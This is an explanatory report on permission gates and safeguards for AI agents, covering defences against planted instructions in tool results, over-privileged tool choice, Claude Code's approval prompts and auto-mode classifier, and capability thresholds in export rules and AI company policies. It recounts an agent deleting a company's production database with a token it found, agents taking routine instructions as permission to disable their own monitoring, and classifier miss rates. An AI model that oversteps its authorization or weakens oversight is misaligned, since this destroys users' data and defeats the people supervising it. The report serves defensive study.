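Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel and office tasks while some tool results contain planted instructions. Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

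Progent got these results with automatic approval of every update that widened the agent's permissions, to imitate a careless user. Human approval therefore contributed nothing to them. Most of the improvement came from the initial rules, which reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5% even when Progent never updated them. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every update that widened permissions, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so a reviewer would have had little to read.

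The check guarantees that an agent's authority never grows without approval, but not that the initial rules were right. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes this criticism and notes that writing correct and complete rules by hand is error-prone. In most of the remaining failures on ASB, the attacker's tool had a name and description so similar to a legitimate tool's that Shi and colleagues doubted a person could tell them apart. Progent also cannot stop an attack that uses only allowed calls, such as text that persuades a shopping agent to prefer one seller's product.

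### How PRISM finds the tools a task needs

Progent relies on a language model to judge which tools a task needs. In *PRISM*, Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026) instead test whether a tool is needed by removing it, rerunning the task in a sandbox (an isolated test environment), and measuring how much the success rate falls.

One of their cases is an assistant with 47 tools, 21 of them high-risk, that often has to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. Its success rate was 93%, but fell to 5% without the tool for reading files in cloud storage and to 8% without the tool for creating issues. Removing the command-line tool, which can run almost anything, made no measurable difference; the assistant read a copy of the logs instead. An administrator who went by usage records would have kept that tool, because the assistant had used it in 31% of runs.

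Forty-seven tools have about 141 trillion possible combinations, so PRISM performs only 512 test runs per benchmark and trains a model to predict the rest. It then groups similar tasks into roles and chooses a set of tools for each role to minimize what Luo and colleagues call the blast radius, the share of high-risk tools that an attacker could reach after gaining control through one tool.

The table shows averages over three benchmarks with 325 tasks in total.

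| | Tools available | Tasks completed | Blast radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 45.7 | 79.4% | 100% |
| Progent | 14.0 | 76.3% | 33.8% |
| PRISM | 9.9 | 78.2% | 15.9% |

PRISM cut the number of tools per role by 78.3%. Task success fell by 1.2 percentage points, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Luo and colleagues also tested agents on AgentDojo's planted instructions. Agents took at least one high-risk action in 58.2% of cases with full access, 20.5% with Progent and 6.1% with PRISM. Progent's developers reported a much lower figure, 1.0%, but the two are not comparable because Luo and colleagues counted any high-risk action, used a different mix of models and wrote Progent's rules themselves.

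These results come from simulations with older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. PRISM also works only at the first level, so a role that includes a file-reading tool may read any file the tool can reach. An operator could add Progent's rules on arguments, since PRISM acts before a session starts and Progent acts during it.

PRISM assumes that an agent's tasks stay much the same, which is its more serious limitation for gates built early. Luo and colleagues expect agents to fail and to ask users for extra permissions more often when given new kinds of task. Even with the familiar tasks in their tests, 6.8% of sessions produced such a request.

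### When agents choose stronger tools than they need

Even a narrowed set of tools usually leaves the agent some choice. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested which tools agents choose when weaker and stronger ones would both work. Each of their 544 scenarios has a task and six tools, any of which can complete it. In one scenario, the agent must change an employee's manager in a company's records. Three tools do this through the normal personnel system, and three use much more authority, for example by writing directly to the database and skipping the usual checks.

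The weaker tools sometimes returned a temporary error unrelated to permissions. Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a stronger tool before trying all the weaker ones.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The small open model Qwen3-8B did it in 64.9%, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%. Errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 started with a stronger tool in 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 more after trying one weaker tool, and in another 35 after trying two.

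Ordinary safety training did not reliably reduce over-privileged tool choices. One training method reduced Qwen2.5-7B's harmful behaviour on a standard test from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests has not necessarily learned to use a tool with limited privileges for harmless ones. Training aimed specifically at over-privileged choices worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%.

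An easier approach is to tell the agent how powerful each tool is. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They reran the 544 scenarios on eight models, labelling every tool with its class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. In these tests, the first call to every weaker tool failed, and a second call succeeded.

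The privilege labels reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, with the largest reduction on Qwen3.5-397B. Labels that gave irrelevant information (the tool's typical response time) did not reduce them on any model. But on most models the privilege labels mainly delayed the use of stronger tools. For example, in a task to publish an article, Qwen3.5-397B without labels tried one weaker tool, got an error and switched to a stronger one. With labels, it tried each of the three weaker tools once and then used the same stronger tool.

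Labels worked better with an instruction to use the least authority necessary and to retry before escalating. With both, Qwen3.5-397B retried the first tool and succeeded. Across all scenarios, the share it completed without a stronger tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%, the largest gain of any model. Five of the eight models never completed a third of the scenarios without a stronger tool. Some models avoided the stronger tools by giving up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely escalated, but without the instruction it completed only 19.9% of scenarios, usually because it stopped after three errors.

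This would happen less often in normal use, where tools don't fail constantly. When no tool failed, two of the Qwen models used a stronger tool in only 6% to 8% of scenarios. Labels also don't enforce anything, so they can only supplement a gate.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 an agent responded to an obstacle in a similar way, with real data. PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. Its founder, Crane, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's production database, which held its customers' live data. According to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry, this happened on 24 April while the agent was working on a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's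 *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026) retells the founder's account of the cause. The agent ran into a credential that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It lacked permission to do that, but it found a token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it also worked for everything else in Railway's API, including deletion.

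Abdelwahab, giving Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees that the token was far too broad. It had account-wide scope, the widest that Railway offers. Narrower tokens existed, but the setup process did not make it obvious which one to choose. Users had 48 hours to undo a deletion made in Railway's web dashboard, but the API deleted the volume immediately. In an earlier post on the delay, Abdelwahab explained that the code deleted a volume immediately if a request lacked certain details, such as the user, which is the opposite of a fail-safe default.

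Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway also extended the 48-hour delay to its API.

The first level of narrowing would have prevented the deletion if Railway had enforced it by limiting the token to domains. Leaving a deletion tool off the agent's own list would not have helped, because the agent sent its command directly to Railway's API. A third-level rule confining the token to the staging environment would also have saved the database, but it would have made the token useless for managing the live site's domains.

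Surapani and colleagues explain that a gate close to the model has more information about the task but is easier for an agent to bypass than a gate at the service. The service's gate often has no information beyond whose credential it received. Railway, for example, could not tell that the request came from an agent doing test work. The two gates therefore work best together, with firm limits in the credential and task-specific rules near the agent.

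### What to decide before the agents arrive

A gate built now will have to handle calls from agents that do not exist yet. Its designers can leave most of the rules for later, but they have to decide at the start whether the gate will have a fail-safe default like Progent's, which keeps each new tool unavailable until someone allows it. Without that default, the gate will control a shrinking share of agents' tools as they gain new ones.

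They also need to decide who may widen an agent's authority, and how far. Parkinson and colleagues propose an "elastic" scheme in which an agent has a small set of baseline permissions and can borrow more for a limited time. The agent's owner limits how much it can borrow, and the organization's security staff set a ceiling that nobody can raise during a task. Nobody has tested the scheme with real agents.

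The ceiling applies to combinations of permissions. In their example, no session may combine untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change things. A permission still counts after the agent returns it, because the agent keeps the information it read. An agent that has read public issues and then private code could not publish anything for the rest of the session. This would stop the GitHub attack even if no one recognized the planted instruction. It would also stop a developer from moving private code into a public repository, unless the owner made an exception.

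Parisel (2026) argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that reviewing each agent's permissions separately misses what several agents can do together. For example, an agent with no access to sensitive data may be able to approve another agent's request for it. Parisel therefore proposes mapping which agents can influence one another, through messages or through files that one writes and another reads, and assessing their combined authority. This map is much easier to draw before a company has thousands of agents.

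Rules about reading, sending and deleting apply equally to weak and strong agents, so they suit a gate built early. But the same permission lets a stronger agent do more. With read access to a repository, one agent can summarize the code, and a stronger one may find exploitable flaws in it. An organization that replaces the model behind an agent should therefore review the agent's permissions, even if none of them has changed.

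## Do people keep using the gate?

Progent rarely needed a person's approval. Coding agents have usually asked for it much more often, stopping before each command until the user clicks "approve". Such a gate stops a dangerous command only if the user reads the request, understands it and is willing to refuse. The usual explanation for why these gates fail is approval fatigue, in which users who have seen many requests tend to approve new ones without reading them.

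### Android's permission screens

In 2011, Android phones listed the permissions an app wanted before installing it, and users could accept all of them or cancel. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) tested whether people looked at the list. In a survey of 308 users, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. The researchers also watched 24 people install a coupon app. Four looked at the permissions, ten knew about the list but didn't look, and ten had never noticed it.

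Three of the ten participants who knew about the list said they used to look at it but had stopped. Another participant used to worry about apps that requested her location, but stopped because so many did. About 90% of apps triggered a warning, so a warning was little help in judging whether an app was dangerous.

Many users also misunderstood the list. Only 8 of 302 people answered three questions about permissions correctly. The permission to make phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought it let an app charge their credit card as knew what it did. Reducing the number of requests solves only part of the problem, because users who read every screen but misunderstand what they read are no safer.

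### What a 97% approval rate means

In manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, needs approval before it runs a shell command, a typed instruction that can do almost anything on the computer that the user can. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users approve 93% of permission prompts. In August, its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported 97%.

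Users could read every command and still approve nearly all of them. If one command in a hundred were harmful and users stopped every one of those, they would still approve 99%. Anthropic has better evidence of inattention: users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code describes before starting a task, but only 3% of commands. People are clearly willing to refuse when the question interests them. But users may also reject a plan for being clumsy or slow, while a routine command gives them fewer reasons to object, so the gap isn't a measure of carelessness.

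In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. 36% said this about accessing the internet or outside services, and 21% about reading passwords and other sensitive files. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

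Developers who knew of the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both how many incidents they heard of and how many prompts they clicked through. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to check their requests less. Volunteers reported their own habits, so the results can't show what causes what, but people seldom exaggerate their carelessness in surveys.

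Some prompts don't give even a careful reader enough information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a prompt may show the command that starts a script but not what the script will do to the user's files. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the harm from an action can depend on what the agent did earlier, so seeing the action alone may not be enough to judge it.

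### How one click widens the gate

Anthropic's documentation shows an example prompt for a command that runs a project's tests. The user can approve the command, approve it and stop being asked about commands of that form, approve it and switch to auto mode, or refuse. Two of the three approvals also change what the agent may do later. Progent would treat either change as widening the agent's authority and ask about it separately. In Claude Code, the user can make either change with the same click that approves the current command.

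Users can also write their own rules. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created at least one rule allowing shell commands, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules cover interpreters, which are programs that run code written in languages such as Python. Someone tired of approving test scripts might allow every Python command. But Python code can delete files, send data or start other programs, and the agent can write that code itself, so Anthropic regards such a rule as practically the same as allowing everything.

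| Choice | What can now run without a question | How common it is |
|---|---|---|
| Approve once | Only this command | 97% of prompts |
| "Don't ask again" | Every command of the same form | 62% of users have chosen this for shell commands or used bypass mode |
| A rule for an interpreter | Any program in that language | 43% of active command-line users |
| A rule for the whole shell | Any shell command | 5% of active command-line users |
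| Bypass mode | Nearly everything | 25% of interactive sessions start this way |

Bypass mode turns the prompts off, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in it. Of the four ways a gate can fail, this is the one where the owner switches it off. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, rules that forbid an action still apply in bypass mode, so if users lose patience with the prompts and turn them off, any prohibitions they wrote in advance remain in force.

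People approve everything automatically more often as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes earlier Anthropic data in which new users did so in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Watching works for mistakes that unfold slowly, but it would not have saved the PocketOS database, which an agent deleted in nine seconds.

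### The study of 1,053 testers

To compare people with an automatic check, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They used Claude Code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it was harmless because only the text of the prompt had changed.

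The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions instead of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and would have allowed 6 that they refused.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
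| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The tester and the classifier would both have approved the same 110 dangerous commands. Requiring approval from both would have stopped the other 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. Adding a person to the classifier would therefore have required an enormous number of clicks and stopped almost no additional dangerous commands.

If the two checks had been independent, with testers catching the classifier's misses as often as they caught dangerous commands in general, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed. They refused 6, which suggests that the commands that fooled the classifier also tended to fool people. The result depends on how attentive the reviewers are. If they had caught half of those 116, the total would have risen to 995, or 94%.

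Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been approving quickly from the start. Fatigue within the session also can't explain why testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands near the beginning. They may already have had a habit of approving prompts, failed to understand the commands, or not cared what happened to a test machine.

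That last possibility is a weakness of the study. Nobody was protecting their own code or their employer's customers, and a developer with something to lose might read more carefully. But people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated. Anthropic also sells the product that came out ahead. Its article gives no count of the harmless commands that the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

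Still, real developers would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the classifier. Willison (2026), a programmer who has often warned about the security of coding agents, accepts that the classifier is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He also notes that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

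### When people refuse more often

People did much better in an experiment with fewer questions in plainer language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve or deny every action blocked 59.6% of the ones that went beyond the request.

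That is more than four times the rate in Anthropic's study, but the tasks were very different. Each prompt described the action in ordinary words, with the amount or the recipient. More than a third of the actions were overreach, so participants had regular reminders that the assistant could go wrong. The exercise took about 11 minutes, which is too short to test fatigue, but it shows that people can use an approval gate when they understand the question and sometimes have a reason to say no.

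Asking participants less often did not make them stricter. In a second group, an AI model reviewed the actions first. It allowed 8 and passed the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 cases of overreach. The gate still failed almost half the time because participants, who made the final decision, were inclined to say yes and approved 46% of those 7 cases.

A third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. When asked during the day, they approved two-thirds of the overreach put to them, and the group blocked only about 40% of overreach overall. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that users will settle the policy in advance.

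### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's answer to approval fatigue is to take most of the questions away from the user. As described in March, auto mode handles an action in these steps:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, run immediately. So do actions covered by the user's narrower rules, but auto mode suspends rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run, because the user can review them later in the project's history.
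3. Everything else goes to the classifier, a language model. In the first stage it gives a quick yes or no, with an instruction to block when in doubt.
4. If the first stage flags the action, the second stage examines the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.
5. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the question goes to the user.

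The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the results of earlier tool calls, which might contain planted instructions. It mainly has to judge whether the user authorized a particular action, whereas the classifiers on requests to Fable 5 judge whether a topic is dangerous.

Anthropic published these error rates in March.

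| Test | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is an attempt by the agent to help that goes beyond what the user authorized, such as using a credential it happened to find. With the first stage alone, the gate would block about one harmless action in 12. Adding the second stage reduces that to one in 250, but more than doubles the share of overeager actions that get through. That trade is sensible if the user would otherwise switch to bypass mode, but bad if the user would otherwise have read every command. Anthropic makes the same distinction, and says auto mode does not replace careful human review of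 high-stakes systems.

The 17% comes from only 52 actions, with about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. It is still a better guide to the difficult cases than the 11% that the classifier missed in the tester study, where the commands were chosen to be clearly dangerous. Auto mode did far worse on deliberately ambiguous tasks, which *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes as a different workload from ordinary use. The paper found that auto mode missed 81% of actions that went too far, including file edits that never reach the classifier, and that the classifier missed 70% of those it did evaluate.

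In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to tidy up proposed changes does not authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history. Agents also make this mistake. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

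A classifier's maker can improve it, which gives it a clear advantage over a tired user. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks testing auto mode with synthetic attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%, and it also improved on attacks Anthropic had never had access to.

### Evidence from real sessions

Anthropic also looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm, on the level of deleting rows from a live database, occurred without the user's explicit request in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

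These sessions involved real work, which the tester study lacked, but they are not a random sample. They come only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and only from sessions already flagged as suspicious. The percentages therefore don't show how often harm occurs in each mode. If the safety systems flagged auto-mode sessions 2.6 times as readily, the two modes would be equally harmful overall. People who choose auto mode may also differ from those who don't in their experience or the kind of work they do.

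In another test, the company Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack three Claude models with planted instructions while auto mode was on, and none succeeded. This is only weak evidence that the gate works, because Anthropic's latest models also resisted nearly all the attacks in bypass mode, where an average of 0.09% succeeded, so the gate had almost nothing to stop.

Anthropic was confident enough in auto mode to make it the default. New sessions on its individual and team plans began starting in auto mode on 14 August. By 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan did so, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Users can still switch to manual approval.

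### Questions worth asking a person

Approval prompts are a particularly poor fit for a gate built before the danger arrives, because every request until then is harmless. If the first dangerous request comes after two years, a developer who answers 50 prompts a day, 250 days a year, will already have approved 25,000 safe ones, far more than the Android users who stopped looking had approved.

It is better to ask people rarely, and about things they can judge. Of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 65% wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when their instructions were ambiguous. Those who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to allow several of the riskiest kinds of action, including destructive commands. A prompt that listed the files a command would delete might have a similar effect,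 since the user would have something concrete to check.

For the most dangerous actions, it may be better to offer no "approve" button. Anthropic designed auto mode's classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, which takes a deliberate decision and can't happen through habitual clicking. Willison would go further and run agents without access to any data or tools that could do serious harm.

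## Can a gate be designed for a capability nobody has seen?

A designer can remove the "approve" button only for actions somebody has already thought of. A gate for a future capability has to use something people can measure today as a stand-in for the danger, such as a chip's speed or how closely a DNA order resembles a known toxin. Choosing that stand-in is the specification problem. If the stand-in doesn't match the danger, the gate lets through what its designers feared or blocks things nobody objects to, even though its mechanism works perfectly.

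### Chips just below the line

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips suited to training advanced AI. Officials could not measure what a buyer would do with a chip, so they based the rule on two numbers from its data sheet. A chip needed a licence if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and had a performance score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations the chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.

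Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for AI, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so the rule only just covered the A100.

Requiring both numbers made sense because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly swap results, so a fast chip with slow links, such as a gaming card, looked much less worrying. But it also let a manufacturer escape the rule by lowering only one number. Within about a month Nvidia announced the A800, which was an A100 with its links cut to 400 gigabytes a second and its arithmetic speed unchanged. Nvidia later modified the more powerful H100 in the same way to make the H800.

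Slower links made large training runs less efficient but didn't prevent them. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model, which rivalled leading American ones, on 2,048 H800s.

The Commerce Department closed the gap on 17 October 2023 by dropping link speed from the test, so that a score of 4,800 was enough to restrict a chip. It also added a threshold for performance density, the score divided by the chip's area, so that buyers could not replace one restricted chip with several small ones. For chips in a lower band, which started at a score of 2,400 for designs of moderate density, exporters had to at least notify the government before selling.

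| Chip | Performance score | Link speed (GB/s) | Under the 2022 rule | Under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Free to sell | Restricted |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Restricted | Restricted |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Free to sell | Restricted |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not yet designed | Free to sell |

Nvidia designed the H20 for the new rule, and its score is 1.3% below the lower band. But the H20 has faster memory than the H100, and running a finished model depends heavily on how fast the chip can fetch the model's weights from memory. The H20 was therefore much better at running models than its score suggests. This became more important as developers began to get better answers by having models reason at length, which takes a lot of computing after training.

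Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around the line to enable AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day". Sixteen months later, in April 2025, the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence. In July it agreed to let sales resume.

The 2023 rule also had the drawback of covering a consumer product, Nvidia's RTX 4090. This graphics card for gamers had a score of about 5,300, and Nvidia brought out a slightly slower version for Chinese customers.

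This happened without smuggling or any failure of the mechanism. An exporter needs a precise limit to know what it may sell, but its engineers can then design products that fall just within that limit. The department revised the rule within about a year, which is quick for a regulation, but the revision did not affect the A800s and H800s already in Chinese data centres.

### DNA orders that match nothing on the list

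Biologists can order DNA from companies that make it to a specified sequence. Many of these companies compare orders with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins, and staff review the matches. This screening uses resemblance to something known to be dangerous as a stand-in for danger. That was sensible while people mostly ordered natural sequences or close copies of them. But a protein is dangerous because of what it does, and AI design tools can now propose proteins that might do the same thing as a known dangerous one with a quite different sequence.

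In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Science, 2025), Wittmann and colleagues tested whether existing screening would detect such redesigns and set out to repair it if it didn't. The Microsoft-led team used openly available software to generate more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern, then ran the sequences through four screening programs. They worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins.

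The programs could not reliably detect the redesigned sequences, and one flagged only 23% of them. The researchers kept the finding confidential while they worked with the programs' makers on an update, much as security researchers do with a software flaw. After the update, the programs flagged an average of 72% of all the redesigned sequences and 97% of those judged most likely to keep the original protein's function.

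The 97% figure is the better measure of safety, because a redesigned protein that no longer works isn't a threat. A program tuned to also catch every non-working variant would flag more harmless orders for staff to review.

The updated programs still missed about 3% of the versions most likely to work. That likelihood came from computer predictions, which could be wrong in either direction. The programs also still look for relatives of known proteins, so they might miss an entirely new harmful protein that resembles nothing in the database. And the update can't help at a company that doesn't screen its orders.

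Even so, this repair went better than the one to the chip rule. The researchers looked for the gap before anyone was known to have used it, whereas the Commerce Department learned of its gap from a product launch. Only a few software makers had to act, and once a DNA company installs the update, it applies to every later order.

### Safeguards for a model that might not need them

AI companies have tried to write rules about the danger itself. Their frameworks set capability thresholds, each describing a dangerous ability, and list the safeguards the company should have once a model reaches them. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December. Capability thresholds move the specification problem from the rule to the tests, because the company still has to infer from exams, benchmarks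 and expert trials whether a model has the ability.

Anthropic had to make that judgement in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. One threshold in its policy was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Models that crossed the threshold needed the ASL-3 protections, a package of security measures and blocking classifiers. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed it, but turned the protections on anyway. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) applies them to models that have crossed the threshold and to those "for which crossing the threshold has not been ruled out".

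This reverses the burden of proof. A company that waits for evidence of danger leaves the gate open while its tests are inconclusive, and such tests often are. Anthropic conceded that nobody could base a numerical estimate of the risk on real-world statistics.

Although Anthropic was very cautious about whether the model was dangerous, it still had to design the protections around assumptions about which dangers mattered. It assumed that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it concentrated on bypasses that work across nearly every question in a field. It accepted weaker protection against someone who needs only a little help, and against approaches to these weapons that it had not studied. It also rejected a reading of its own policy that would have required perfect safeguards, because it judged that the drawbacks would be out of proportion to the benefits. Legitimate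 users who needed more access could apply for an exemption.

That bet seems reasonable, since easy bypasses that worked on almost any question were widely available when Anthropic first wrote the rule. But a precaution like this is hard to withdraw, because if no test can settle whether a model is dangerous, it is also hard to show that the safeguards are unnecessary. Fourteen months later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still promised to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections.

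OpenAI applied the same standard to cyberattacks in 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 7 August, said the company "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Twenty-five days later, it concluded that Astra had reached that level. Because OpenAI acted before it was certain, Astra had stronger protection during those 25 days.

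The July break-in at Hugging Face had already exposed a weakness in the same framework. OpenAI's definition of Critical concerns what a model can do to well-defended targets, but a model below that level can still attack weaker ones. A critic had expressed unease about the cyber thresholds in an April 2025 post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, while welcoming the new attention to models misbehaving inside the company. After the break-in, OpenAI announced that it needed a broader approach and would revise the framework, whose last published update dated from April 2025.

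### Three years of changing thresholds

The list of revisions in Anthropic's policy is unusually good evidence of how hard it is to write these rules in advance. Under the 2023 version, a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own would trigger stricter safeguards. A year later, Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not call for ASL-3 protections. It kept the threshold only as a checkpoint that prompts further testing.

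Anthropic also dropped a numerical safety margin. In its first policy, the company sought a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the danger level, measured in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. By October 2024, it thought the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be.

A buffer of this kind also gives less warning as progress speeds up, which is when a company would most need it. In an example in the current policy, effective compute grows ninefold in a year, threefold from more computing power and threefold from better algorithms. At that rate, a sixfold buffer lasts log 6 / log 9 = 0.82 years, or about ten months. If progress doubles in speed, effective compute grows 81-fold in a year and the buffer lasts about five months.

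The policy uses that doubling in its threshold for automated AI research. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double its previous pace, plausibly largely because of automation, with further acceleration likely. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that AI tools that merely offset a slowdown from other causes would not meet the threshold. Someone worried about AI systems doing most of the research with little supervision might set a different threshold. Anthropic admits that its own "has proven difficult to operationalize".

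The capability was still hard to recognize when it came close. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, examined Anthropic's August risk report with access to private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

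*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. The day before, in its safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. A forecast is the right kind of evidence for a gate meant to act early, but it gives outsiders little to check.

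### If a rival moves first

Both frameworks take account of what competitors do. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

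Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. The obvious objection is that if every company has such a clause, the least careful one can loosen the rules for all of them. OpenAI's conditions partly answer this, but OpenAI decides whether they are met. The critic who worried about its cyber thresholds made a more basic complaint: the framework does not specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. If that is right, OpenAI could lower its standard without using the clause.

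According to Semafor, Anthropic went further in February 2026 by dropping its pledge to pause, and an executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. Its earlier policy had committed it not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did.

The policy's argument is about the total risk from all developers. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful developers determine how fast the technology advances, and the company that stopped can no longer do safety research on advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

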